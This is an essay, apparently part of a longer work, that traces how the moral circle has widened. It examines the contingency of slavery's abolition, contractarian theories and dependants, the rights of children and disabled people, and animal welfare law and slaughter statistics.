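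There are a few possible cases of independent abolition, but each has a problem. Slavery had died out in England and France by the end of the twelfth century, but lords replaced it with serfdom, which tied peasants to the land, and both countries later enslaved Africans on a huge scale. Several Chinese rulers restricted slavery, but it came back under later dynasties. Korea's government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves in 1801, apparently without Western influence, but private owners kept theirs until the 1890s. Russia freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs in 1861, though by then its rulers knew a great deal about Western Europe. Haiti's revolution owed little to British campaigners, but it began during the French Revolution. There may be no case of a general ban on slavery that was adopted for moral reasons and without contact with the Anglo-American movement.

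The best reply is that a second independent case hardly had time to happen. Within a few years of its own ban, Britain began pressing other countries to act. Few of them had industrialised by then, so nobody can know what they would have done on their own. A single case is consistent with a lucky accident, but also with a development that was bound to start somewhere and spread before it could start independently elsewhere.

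An event can also be unlikely in any one decade but very likely in the long run. Suppose an industrial society with a free press had a 10 per cent chance per decade of producing a successful abolition movement. The chance of at least one success would be 65 per cent over a century and 88 per cent over two, even in a single country. The 10 per cent is invented, and the chance might fall as slave owners grew richer. But Brown's evidence is mostly about how unlikely the movement was to begin in the 1780s. He accepts that the American Revolution put slavery on the political agenda for good, and that success became far more likely once a permanent movement existed.

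Industry alone would probably not have ended slavery. British cotton mills increased the demand for American slaves, and machines did not harvest most of the South's cotton until after the Second World War. Many slaves throughout history were servants, craftsmen, officials or victims of sexual exploitation, and steam engines could not replace them. Industrial states also returned to forced labour on a large scale. In 1944 about a quarter of Nazi Germany's workforce were prisoners of war or foreign workers, most of whom had been forced to come. In the early 1950s Soviet camps, labour colonies and exile settlements held about five million people.

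Wider voting rights are a more plausible cause. When pressed for an economic argument against his own view, Brown suggested that democratic reforms brought in middling voters who were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who resented slave owners' privileges. Britain's electoral reform of 1832 was not about slavery, but it removed many of the slave owners' allies from Parliament a year before emancipation. The United States, however, gave the vote to most white men while slavery was expanding, and southern voters went to war to keep slavery.

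So the date of abolition was probably an accident, and its worldwide reach was even more of one, since countries such as Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia abolished slavery under foreign pressure. Brown thinks slavery in the Americas could easily have lasted into the early twentieth century. It is a much stronger claim that slavery would have survived in every industrial democracy until today, and the history of a single wave of abolition cannot establish it.

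### Freedom without equal standing

After slavery ended, former slaves remained far below their former owners, and some of the beliefs that kept them there had grown stronger while slavery was under attack. If all men had natural rights, anyone defending slavery had to explain why Africans did not. Some defenders turned to scientific racism, the attempt to prove that humanity consists of races with unequal abilities. In the 1830s and 1840s the Philadelphia doctor Samuel Morton filled skulls with seed or lead shot to compare their volume, and the Alabama doctor Josiah Nott, who owned slaves, used such results to argue that Black people were unfit for freedom. Belief in universal rights could therefore lead people to exclude others more thoroughly, by denying that they were fully human.

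These theories lasted almost a century longer than slavery. They influenced immigration laws and colonial rule, and in Germany they merged with the eugenic ideas that doctors used to justify killing disabled people. In the American South, white governments introduced Jim Crow, a system of laws that segregated Black people and kept them from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. The amendment that abolished slavery also allowed forced labour as a punishment for crime, so southern states put prisoners, most of them Black, to work for private companies or on state plantations. Parchman Farm in Mississippi, one of these plantations, ended its worst practices only in the 1970s, under pressure from the courts.

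European governments even used the fight against slavery to justify conquest. Brown calls that fight an alibi for colonising Africa. In 1889 Belgium's king, Leopold II, hosted an international conference against the African slave trade, and over the next two decades his agents in the Congo took hostages and killed villagers to force others to collect rubber. France did not abolish forced labour in its colonies until 1946.

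Open racial hierarchy lost most of its respectability between about 1940 and 1970. Nazi crimes discredited racial science, and dozens of former colonies joined the United Nations and voted against racial discrimination. Black Americans organised boycotts, lawsuits and marches, which led to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. As with abolition, rivalry between nations helped the reformers. In 1952 the American justice department told the Supreme Court that segregation was helping communist propaganda.

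Attitudes have changed a great deal since then. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. Conditions have changed less, and in 2022 the typical white household still had about six times the wealth of the typical Black one. South Africa shows that racial exclusion can last for decades in an industrial economy. In 1948, as such laws were losing support elsewhere, its white voters elected the government that introduced apartheid, and the system lasted until the early 1990s despite protests and sanctions.

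### Forced labour today

The latest official figures come from *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the United Nations agencies for labour and migration (the ILO and IOM) and the human rights group Walk Free. The report estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, or 3.5 in every thousand. Another 22 million were in forced marriages, for a total of 49.6 million in "modern slavery". UN News' *Global modern slavery rises to 50 million* (2025) still used the rounded total.

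These figures cover more than legal slavery, so comparing them with the number of slaves in 1860 does not show that slavery has grown. The ILO's 1930 convention defines forced labour as any work that a person has not volunteered for and does under threat of a penalty, so it can exist without anyone owning the worker. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (ILO, Walk Free and IOM, 2025) lists slavery from birth as only one of many ways people end up in forced labour. The most common form of coercion is withholding wages so that people lose what they have earned if they leave, which affects 36 per cent of those in forced labour. Many of them are in terrible situations, but they are not anyone's legal property, and their children do not inherit their status.

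A fair comparison would apply the modern definition to the past, counting chattel slaves, Russian serfs, sailors forced into the navy and many indentured servants. Nobody has a reliable total for 1800, but it would almost certainly be a much larger share of humanity than 3.5 in a thousand. The recent trend is less encouraging, since the estimate rose by 2.7 million between 2016 and 2021.

Private employers and traffickers are responsible for 86 per cent of forced labour, and most of them are breaking the law. Governments impose the remaining 14 per cent, on about 3.9 million people. More than half of those cases involve the abuse of compulsory prison labour, and another quarter involve the abuse of conscription.

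## Why were children and disabled people included when they had little bargaining power?

Enslaved people had some bargaining power, because their owners needed their labour and feared their revolts. A newborn has none, and neither does an adult who has had severe brain damage since birth. Yet almost every government now recognises rights for both, and rich countries spend heavily on their care. This would be unlikely if people cared only about those who could reward or punish them.

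In his 1751 chapter *Of Justice*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought compassion would oblige us to treat them gently, but it would be our only restraint. Justice would not apply, and they could hold no rights or property against us.

Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, argues that Hume was less harsh than this suggests. In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume counted a father's care for his children and a rich man's help for the needy as moral obligations. Sugden thinks Hume considered them as strict as the duty to repay a debt, though they came from natural sympathy rather than the usefulness of a rule. British parishes at the time also had to support destitute residents and pauper children out of local property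 taxes, so the law protected some people who had nothing to bargain with.

Hume also thought that the rules of justice begin within families, spread when families join into a society, and spread again when societies start dealing with one another, because the rules are then useful over a larger area. This process extends justice to foreign merchants but not to abandoned babies.

The philosopher David Gauthier developed a stricter version of the argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He defended contractarianism, the view that moral rules are terms self-interested parties would agree to for mutual advantage. He accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality", in a passage that Sugden quotes.

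### Two producers and a dependant

A contractarian bargain starts from the no-agreement payoff, which is what each party would have if the talks failed. Cooperation then creates a surplus, and each party receives:

payoff = no-agreement payoff + a share of the surplus it helps to create

Hardin (2009) points out in *Bargaining for Justice* that the theory covers only these gains from joint work. To set the shares, Gauthier divides each party's actual gain by the largest gain it could have made. He then picks the division in which the smallest of these proportions is as large as possible (*Contractarianism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

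Suppose Anna can grow 10 sacks of grain a year alone, Ben can grow 6, and together they can grow 24. Their surplus is 24 − 16 = 8 sacks. Each could gain at most 8 sacks, so Gauthier's rule gives each half the surplus. Anna gets 10 + 4 = 14 sacks and Ben gets 6 + 4 = 10.

Clara now joins them. She cannot work and needs 5 sacks a year to live. The three together still grow 24 sacks, so she adds nothing to the surplus and gets no share of it. Her no-agreement payoff is also 0, so she gets nothing and starves.

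If Clara had entered the bargain as an equal party, the same rule would have given her a third of the 8 sacks. But Anna and Ben have no reason to let her in, because they can grow everything without her. Other bargaining rules would not help her either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) compares several, and all of them measure gains from the no-agreement point, which favours people who would still do well without an agreement.

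Few people are as helpless as Clara, but *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) notes that the problem extends to anyone who contributes less than they need. If Clara could grow 3 sacks, the others would still have to give her 2 to include her. Being dangerous would help her more, since Anna and Ben might give her sacks in exchange for not burning down the barn.

### From exposure to the priceless child

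A society of pure bargainers would probably raise healthy children, who would one day work, and abandon people like Clara. The history of childhood is partly consistent with this. Roman parents could legally leave an unwanted newborn outdoors. In 1 BC a worker in Alexandria named Hilarion told his pregnant wife in a letter to keep the baby if it was a boy and throw it out if it was a girl. The historian John Boswell estimated in *The Kindness of Strangers* (1988) that parents abandoned 20 to 40 per cent of urban children in the early Roman empire. The evidence for that figure is thin, and strangers rescued many of the babies, often to raise them as slaves. Roman emperors made killing an infant a capital crime in 374, but abandonment continued for centuries.

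Foundling homes included abandoned children in the moral circle but gave their interests very little weight. London's Foundling Hospital opened in 1741, and between 1756 and 1760 Parliament paid it to accept every baby brought to it. Nearly 15,000 arrived and about two thirds of them died, after which Parliament withdrew the money.

Older children were useful as workers, and this often harmed them. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 stopped most textile mills from employing children under nine, but let them employ nine-year-olds for up to 48 hours a week. The American census of 1900 counted 1.75 million workers aged ten to fifteen, about 18 per cent of that age group. The United States had no lasting federal law against child labour until 1938.

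The sociologist Viviana Zelizer argues in *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985) that between the 1870s and the 1930s American children lost their economic value to their parents and became emotionally priceless. In 1896 a Georgia court awarded the parents of a two-year-old killed by a railway company only the cost of his burial, because he was too young to earn anything. In 1979 a New York jury awarded $750,000 to the parents of a three-year-old who had died at a dental clinic. Payments for babies also changed direction. In the 1870s, unmarried mothers paid "baby farmers" about ten dollars to take their infants, but fifty years later adoptive parents were paying a thousand dollars or more for a baby.

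Zelizer's evidence counts against a simple bargaining theory, since American children gained standing as they became more expensive to raise. The law also began to protect children from their own parents, and in 1979 Sweden became the first country to ban parents from hitting them. The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and every member state except the United States has joined it. Practice is still far behind the law, but the gap has narrowed. The ILO and UNICEF estimated that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, down from 246 million in 2000.

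### Disabled people: care, confinement and killing

People cared for disabled members of their groups long before states existed. At Shanidar Cave in Iraq, archaeologists found the remains of a Neanderthal man who had lived for years with a withered arm and probably one blind eye. At Man Bac in Vietnam, a man who lost the use of his legs as a teenager about 4,000 years ago survived for roughly another decade, which would have required daily nursing. A Neanderthal child whose remains were found at Cova Negra in Spain probably had Down's syndrome and lived to about six. These cases prove that some groups cared for people who could give little back, but not how common this was, because a disabled baby killed at birth would rarely leave an identifiable skeleton.

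In the nineteenth century, governments built large asylums and moved many disabled people into them. *Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis, 2005) describes this as removing people from civic and commercial life for their own good. American state institutions for people with intellectual disabilities held about 195,000 residents at their peak in 1967, many in filthy, overcrowded wards.

Supporters of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, went further. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927 by eight votes to one. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure, and Germany sterilised about 400,000 after 1933.

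Nazi Germany then killed the people it considered a burden. Between January 1940 and August 1941, doctors and officials gassed 70,273 asylum patients in a programme now known as T4. They chose victims using forms that recorded each patient's ability to work, and historians who studied the surviving files found that this ability most strongly influenced who lived. One official calculated that the deaths would save more than 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years. After the gassings stopped, staff went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. The total number killed, including children, was probably between 200,000 and 300,000.

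Disabled people gained most of their legal rights after 1970. The US Congress banned discrimination in federally funded programmes in 1973, but the government delayed the rules needed to enforce the ban. In April 1977 disabled protesters occupied federal offices in several cities. About 150 of them stayed in the San Francisco office for more than three weeks, and the government signed the rules before they left. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended the ban to private employers and businesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) explains that refusing a reasonable adjustment, such as a ramp or an interpreter, generally counts as discrimination under the Act. The United Nations adopted a disability convention in 2006, and about 190 parties have joined it.

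Some officials were slow to accept disabled people's new standing. Silvers and Francis describe a wheelchair user in Tennessee who could not crawl back up the stairs to a courtroom after a recess. County officials laughed at him, and the court sent him to jail.

### Family attachment

Love for one's own children is the oldest explanation, and it doesn't depend on bargaining. It can also bring a helpless person into other people's bargains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Andrew Cohen in which a man signs a contract only if the other party grants moral standing to his dog. A parent could do the same for a child. If Anna is Clara's mother and refuses to farm with Ben unless Clara gets 5 sacks, 3 sacks of surplus are left to share. Anna then gets 11.5 and Ben gets 7.5, which is still more than the 6 he could grow alone, so he should agree.

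Ben might reply that Anna can feed Clara out of her own 14 sacks. For most of history, disabled people depended on their families in this way. Parents changed this partly by organising. In 1950 American parents of children with intellectual disabilities founded a national association, and its local groups later sued states to make them provide schooling. In 1975 Congress guaranteed every disabled child a free education, having found that public schools were shutting out about a million of them.

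But parents exposed babies too, and some of the worst decisions about disabled children began with their families. The Nazi killing of disabled children started after a father petitioned Hitler in 1939 for the death of his baby. Smith's *On Letting Some Babies Die* discusses a 1973 American case in which a couple had hoped for a son for ten years, but hesitated to allow surgery when doctors told them that their newborn had a blocked intestine and might have Down's syndrome. In 1982 an Indiana court let the parents of another baby with Down's syndrome refuse surgery, and he died at six days old. Congress responded in 1984 by pressing states to treat such refusals as neglect. Family attachment is a poor explanation for that law, because it overruled the family.

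### Future workers and soldiers

Governments also had a selfish reason to look after children. After army doctors rejected large numbers of British recruits for the Boer War, Parliament authorised school meals in 1906 and medical inspections in schools the next year. This explanation doesn't depend on affection for children. It still fits Zelizer's evidence, because a child who stopped earning wages for her parents to go to school could become more valuable to the state.

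This argument also applies to many disabled adults. The philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that society gains by paying for ramps or training whenever they turn a dependant into a contributor. The 1990 act similarly stated that discrimination cost the country billions of dollars by keeping people needlessly dependent. Silvers and Francis cite figures showing that people with cognitive impairments earned about four times as much in ordinary jobs as in sheltered workshops, which employed disabled people separately and paid them very little. Some of that gap probably arose because ordinary employers hired the more capable workers, but the gap still suggests that many people in the workshops could have contributed more.

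How much someone can contribute depends partly on how others arrange the work. Allen Buchanan and three other philosophers compared full inclusion of people with cognitive impairments to a family playing only card games that its youngest child can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a family can play both simple and hard games. This is a good answer for people who can play some of the games, but not for those who can play none.

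Where people valued others only for their work, those who could not work were in great danger. Nazi Germany's T4 program is the clearest example, but Communist Romania behaved in a similar way without sharing Nazi racial beliefs. It sorted children in its institutions at about the age of three and sent those it called "irrecoverable" to separate homes, where many died of cold, hunger and neglect.

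### Insurance against one's own misfortune

A healthy person who might become disabled has a selfish reason to support care for those who already are. Suppose that one worker in twenty becomes unable to work and then needs 19 units of income a year. The other nineteen can cover this by paying 1 unit each, and a cautious worker would probably think the premium worth paying. This reason applies even to workers who feel no affection for disabled people, as long as they believe they could become disabled themselves.

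The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf's *Strategic Justice* (2019) models how people with little bargaining power could be included. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and one of them may produce a good to share. An active partner who dislikes the offer can destroy the good, but an inactive one can do nothing. Because anyone may be inactive next time, all the players do better if producers always share half, even with partners who cannot retaliate. They enforce this by punishing anyone who has cheated an innocent player.

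Eriksson accepts the result but points out that players lose their reason to share once they can tell who will be inactive for life. A forty-year-old worker may fear a stroke, but she knows she was not born with a severe intellectual disability. Becker's insurance scheme has a related problem. It needs everyone to pay the same premium, and healthy people who know they are at low risk would refuse. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the objection that a system of mutual advantage can never protect vulnerable people, which Vanderschraaf's model answers, from the objection that it protects them only in some circumstances, which the model does not answer.

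The history of welfare fits the insurance explanation fairly well, because people who had worked were often the first to receive benefits. Germany introduced accident insurance for workers in 1884. In 1956 Congress created disability insurance for American workers aged fifty or over who had paid contributions. Adults who had been disabled since childhood could claim only through a parent's contributions. Poor disabled people who had never worked received uneven state aid until 1972, when Congress replaced it with a national payment.

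Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, used the same reasoning in a sermon against T4 in August 1941. He asked what would happen to soldiers who came home crippled, and to everyone in old age, if the state could kill unproductive people. Hitler stopped the gassings three weeks later, though historians disagree about how much the sermon influenced his decision. Galen also called the patients brothers and sisters, so he was not appealing only to self-interest.

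### Protest by disabled adults

The 1977 occupation suggests that some disabled people had more bargaining power than Hume's weak creatures, because they could fill an office, attract reporters and embarrass a government. But the tactic worked partly because the public already had some sympathy for them. Police could easily have removed the protesters, but officials knew how it would look on television to carry out people in wheelchairs, some of whom were risking their health by staying. A regime that did not care about disabled people, or about how it treated them in public, would have had little to fear from the protest.

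Protest also cannot explain the gains of people who could not take part. Adults drafted the 1989 convention for babies, who could not campaign for themselves. Most leaders of the disability movement had physical or sensory impairments, but the laws they won often covered people with severe intellectual disabilities too. This suggests that something besides pressure determined who benefited.

### Rights that do not depend on usefulness

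In 1990 Buchanan contrasted theories like Gauthier's, which he called justice as reciprocity, with subject-centred justice. In subject-centred theories, people's basic claims depend on their needs and capacities, not on what they can do for or to others. Clara's hunger would then give her a claim to food even if Anna and Ben gained nothing by feeding her. Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach is a detailed subject-centred theory. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she lists ten things that everyone should be able to do or enjoy up to a decent minimum, including bodily health, play and emotional attachments. In her theory, a government that leaves people below the minimum treats them unjustly even if they could never repay the cost of helping them.

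Arguments like these justify inclusion, but they explain history only where people acted on similar beliefs, as some did. Jewish and Christian writers condemned leaving babies to die of exposure while Roman law allowed it, although the babies had nothing to offer them. The 1984 law on newborns and the two United Nations conventions also protect people whether or not they will be useful.

Principles can also exclude people, depending on which property counts as important. Many eugenicists saw themselves as idealists acting for future generations. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) revived the social contract, wanted principles that were fair to everyone, but he assumed that the contracting parties would be able to cooperate fully throughout their adult lives and left severe and permanent disability for later legislation. The philosopher Eva Kittay objected that he had overlooked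 both the work of caregivers and how much every human life involves dependence. Later, Buchanan and Russell Powell argued that people are more likely to act on inclusive principles when they feel safe.

### People who will never contribute

Lifelong, severe cognitive disability is the hardest case because most of these explanations do not apply to it. Someone who will never speak or follow an argument cannot work enough to cover the cost of her care, and she cannot organise a protest. Healthy adults also know they were not born with her condition.

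Silvers and Francis give the most promising contractarian reply. They argue that cooperation depends on trust, and that people who cannot bargain can still trust others. If Ben sees Anna keep her promises to Clara, who could never punish her for breaking them, he has good evidence that Anna will keep her promises to him. Clara therefore contributes to the surplus from cooperation. Silvers and Francis concede that the argument does not cover people in deep comas, who presumably cannot trust anyone.

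Beaudry (2021), in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, doubts that a disabled woman's trust in her carer is closely enough related to the confidence that business partners need in each other. He also objects more broadly to the claim that severely disabled people benefit others by creating caring jobs or encouraging better medicine. If a society could get those benefits some other way, it would no longer have a reason to include disabled people. Ben, for example, might learn just as much about Anna from her credit record. The trust argument also has little historical support, since employers and lenders trusted one another in many societies that locked disabled people away.

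That leaves family attachment and principle, which have often worked together. President Kennedy, whose sister Rosemary had an intellectual disability, won new federal money for research and services in 1963. Tom Harkin, the senator who sponsored the 1990 act, had a deaf brother and gave part of his speech on it in sign language. Kittay has written about raising her daughter Sesha, who has profound intellectual disabilities. All three argued for rules that protected many disabled people outside their own families.

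Family attachment is the only one of the five explanations that strictly needs a prior bond. Expected contribution needs only a prospect of gain, and insurance needs only a shared risk. Protest can work without affection if the protesters can do real damage, but the 1977 protesters relied largely on existing sympathy. Principle needs no bond in theory, but the people who fought hardest for severely disabled people were often their relatives.

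Severely disabled people have also gained less protection than the conventions suggest. American state institutions for people with intellectual disabilities now hold fewer than 20,000 residents, about a tenth of their peak. But in England, people with learning disabilities still die about twenty years younger than the rest of the population. Philosophers disagree about what equal standing would require. Nussbaum wants guardians to vote and serve on juries for people who cannot do so themselves, while David Wasserman and Jeff McMahan doubt that a right exercised entirely by someone else would mean much to the person who holds it.

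## Have animals been brought into the circle?

Animals have even less bargaining power than people with severe disabilities, and they have no family ties to lawmakers. If protection depended on these things, animals should have almost no protection. Yet some people were refusing to kill animals more than two thousand years ago, and many countries now punish cruelty to them. However, people also kill far more animals each year than ever before.

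### Non-violence before modern Europe

Jainism, an Indian religion about 2,500 years old, makes non-violence its first vow. Jain texts rank living things by how many senses they have, from plants, which have only touch, to humans and the larger animals, which have five. The texts treat harm to any of them as wrong. The *Acaranga Sutra*, one of the oldest, argues that all creatures love life and hate pain, just as its readers do. Monks strain their drinking water and sweep insects from their path. Lay Jains are vegetarian, and many avoided farming, the most common way of earning a living, because ploughs kill animals in the soil. Jains also believe that killing damages the killer's own soul, so their motives are partly self-interested.

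The emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, turned to Buddhism after a bloody conquest and published his new principles on rocks and pillars. In one edict he reported that his kitchens had once killed hundreds of thousands of animals a day, but now killed only two peacocks and sometimes a deer. A later edict protected parrots, bats, tortoises and many other animals, along with every four-footed creature that was "neither useful nor edible". This law was unusually generous, but it gave the least protection to the animals that people wanted to eat. It protected goats, sheep and pigs only if they were pregnant, nursing or less than six months old.

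In Greece, many followers of Pythagoras refused meat because they thought human souls could be reborn in animals. Later writers relied less on rebirth. The philosopher Porphyry argued in the third century AD that animals feel and reason to some degree, so killing them without need is unjust. But he addressed his advice to philosophers and excused soldiers, athletes and manual workers. Vegetarians remained a small minority. The Romans also killed animals for entertainment, including about 9,000 when the Colosseum opened in AD 80.

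### From Bentham to lobsters

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the best-known modern case for moral concern for animals in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He compared their position to that of slaves and argued that their moral standing depends on whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He did not object to killing them for food, because he thought slaughter was usually quicker than a natural death.

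Parliament passed its first general law against cruelty to animals in 1822. Anyone who "wantonly and cruelly" beat a horse, donkey, sheep or cow could be fined up to £5. The act didn't cover dogs or cats, and courts ruled that it didn't cover bulls either, so bull-baiting stayed legal until 1835. William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the parliamentary fight against slavery, helped found the society that enforced the act.

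Lecky and Darwin both placed animals near the end of their sequences, but Parliament protected horses from cruel drivers eleven years before it voted to free the slaves in its colonies. It also chose to restrict practices that mattered little to its own members. In 1835 it banned bull-baiting and cock-fighting, while fox-hunting, a favourite sport of landowners, stayed legal in England until 2005.

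The latest extension is to invertebrates. The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers all vertebrates other than humans, plus cephalopods such as octopuses and decapod crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. Ministers added the invertebrates after a review of more than 300 studies, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021).

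The act creates a committee that may report on whether the government has given due regard to animal welfare in a policy, and a minister must respond within three months. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The act doesn't forbid anyone to harm an animal. The Conversation quoted the government's assurance that including invertebrates would have "no direct impact on the shellfish catching or restaurant industry".

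Other British laws still cover fewer animals. In *Breaking News*, Veit (2026) published an open letter in which 126 academics and professionals point out that the main welfare law, from 2006, covers neither octopuses nor lobsters. The law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not lobsters. The signatories also want a regular process for deciding when to add new groups, above all insects, which farmers now raise for food and feed. In December 2025 the government declared it unacceptable to boil conscious lobsters. *Boiling Lobsters Was Never The Problem* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2025) objected that this only changes how lobsters die. The Animal Welfare Committee (2026), which advises ministers, still listed a full review of decapod welfare as a later project in its workplan.

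### Eighty-eight billion a year

People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That was 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. In 1961 the total was roughly 8 billion. That was fewer than three animals per person, compared with almost eleven in 2024.

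Most of the growth came from birds. Over the same period, the human population grew about 2.6-fold. The table uses FAO tonnages reported by the Irish Farmers Journal.

| Meat | 1961, million tonnes | 2022, million tonnes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 7.5 | 128.3 | 17-fold |
| Pork | 24.7 | 123 | 5-fold |
| Beef | 27.6 | 66.1 | 2.4-fold |
| Sheepmeat | 5 | 11.1 | 2.2-fold |

Beef production per person fell slightly. But a cow yields about 205 kilograms of meat and a chicken about 1.6, so replacing the meat from one cow takes around 125 chickens. Someone who switches from beef to chicken to help the climate will cause many more animals to die.

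Fish are harder to count because the FAO records them by weight, so researchers divide the tonnage of each species by the typical weight of one fish. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to estimate that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. Fishcount, a research and campaign group, estimates that fishing boats caught 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year between 2000 and 2019. About half of these went into fishmeal and oil. On these estimates, people kill well over ten fish for every land animal.

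Factory farms keep large numbers of animals at high density, mostly indoors. No official body counts these animals, but Green Queen, a food news site, reports an estimate of 23 billion at any moment, or 74 per cent of farmed land animals. Breeding has also made chickens grow much faster. When the poultry scientist Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised different strains on the same feed, a 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks and a 2005 strain weighed 4.2. Such fast growth often causes leg and heart problems.

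### More species protected, more animals killed

In 2022, an act of Parliament added thousands of species to those that British law recognises as sentient. By that measure, the moral circle grew a great deal. But the number of animals killed also grew. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* gives a worldwide figure of 83 billion for 2022, and by 2024 the number had risen to 87.9 billion. If 74 per cent of the extra animals came from factory farms, about 3.6 billion more factory-farmed animals were killed in 2024 than in 2022. Most of them were outside Britain, but the act would not have protected them in Britain either.

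The numbers may have risen because chicken got cheaper, not because people care less about chickens than they did in 1961. Chicken was expensive then, and people with the same slight concern for birds will eat more of them when the price falls. Still, the increase suggests how slight that concern is. In many countries, people care enough about chickens to make kicking one for fun a crime, but not enough to give up a small saving on the price of the meat.

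### Cage bans up to December 2026

The European Union banned bare "battery" cages for hens from 2012 but allowed larger "enriched" ones with perches and nests. In 2021, after nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition called End the Cage Age, the European Commission promised to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and the campaigners sued. On 25 November 2026 an EU court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty to publish a new timetable. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that the Commission remains free to drop the ban.

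The Commission plans to propose rules for chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027. It has set no date for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft that would give existing egg farms twelve years to convert. About 135 million hens, 34.5 per cent of the EU flock, were in enriched cages in 2025. Britain proposes to phase out its cages by 2032, which would affect almost six million hens, according to Compassion in World Farming's *End the Cage Age for UK hens*.

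The United States has no national ban on cages, but Poultry Times lists ten states with laws requiring cage-free eggs. The cage-free share of the national flock rose from 12.9 per cent in 2017 to 24 per cent in 2021, according to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*. The Humane League's *The Tipping Point* (2025) reports that the share reached 45.7 per cent in June 2025, when 154.9 million hens were still in cages, the fewest on record.

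The US agriculture department estimated that there were about 148.8 million cage-free hens on 1 July 2026 (USDA, 2026), and its *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) gives a total of 312 million hens laying eggs for eating. The cage-free share had therefore risen again, to about 48 per cent, but the number of hens in cages had also risen, by 8 million in a year to some 163 million. Bird flu had killed many hens before the 2025 count, and farmers restocked both caged and cage-free barns.

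### The meat paradox

Most people dislike harming animals but enjoy eating them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to reduce the conflict is to think less of the animals. Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2010) gave 108 people either dried beef or nuts to eat and then asked which animals deserved moral concern. Those who had eaten beef chose fewer animals and gave a cow lower moral status. In a 2012 experiment by Brock Bastian and colleagues, 66 meat-eaters attributed fewer mental abilities to an animal when told it was going to slaughter than when told it was moving to another field. These are small experiments on momentary judgements, but the second result is hard to attribute to ignorance, since the animal was the same in both cases.

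Children seem to learn part of the adult attitude toward animals. In two studies with 622 participants, Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whether they would save people or dogs or pigs in danger, varying the number of each. Almost all adults chose to save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most would save ten pigs over one human. In a 2022 study of 479 people, Luke McGuire and colleagues found that children aged nine to eleven considered eating animals less acceptable than adults did.

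Children don't buy food or run farms, though, and some don't know what they are eating. When Erin Hahn and colleagues (2021) questioned 176 American children aged four to seven, 41 per cent thought bacon came from a plant. A child who thinks that can care about pigs without seeing a reason to give up bacon.

Adults also vote for more animal protection than they pay for as shoppers. In 2018, 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals without enough room to turn around. The year before, only about one in eight American hens was cage-free. *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, a 2019 article by the economists Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk, examines this pattern. It need not be hypocrisy, because a shopper who pays more for eggs changes almost nothing alone, whereas a law makes everyone pay and changes the whole industry.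 The pork industry's allies in Congress tried to override such laws, but Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* reports that the attempt failed.

### Dogs, mice and pigs

Some animals are better protected than others partly because people are fond of them and see how they are treated. In 1966 *Life* magazine published photographs of starving dogs at a dealer who supplied laboratories, and within months Congress passed its first law on research animals. That law does not cover animals raised for food or the rats and mice that make up most of the animals in American laboratories. The pets that people lost to dealers were rarely mice, and covering mice would have cost researchers far more.

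Farmed animals are usually out of sight, and some American states have tried to keep them that way by making undercover filming on farms a crime. Laboratories are also closed to the public, so low visibility can't fully explain why farmed animals are less protected than laboratory animals. British researchers carried out about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 2023, and they need a licence, which regulators grant only after weighing the harm to each animal against the likely benefit. British farmers don't have to show that the meat justifies the harm, although the country's slaughterhouses kill around a billion chickens a year.

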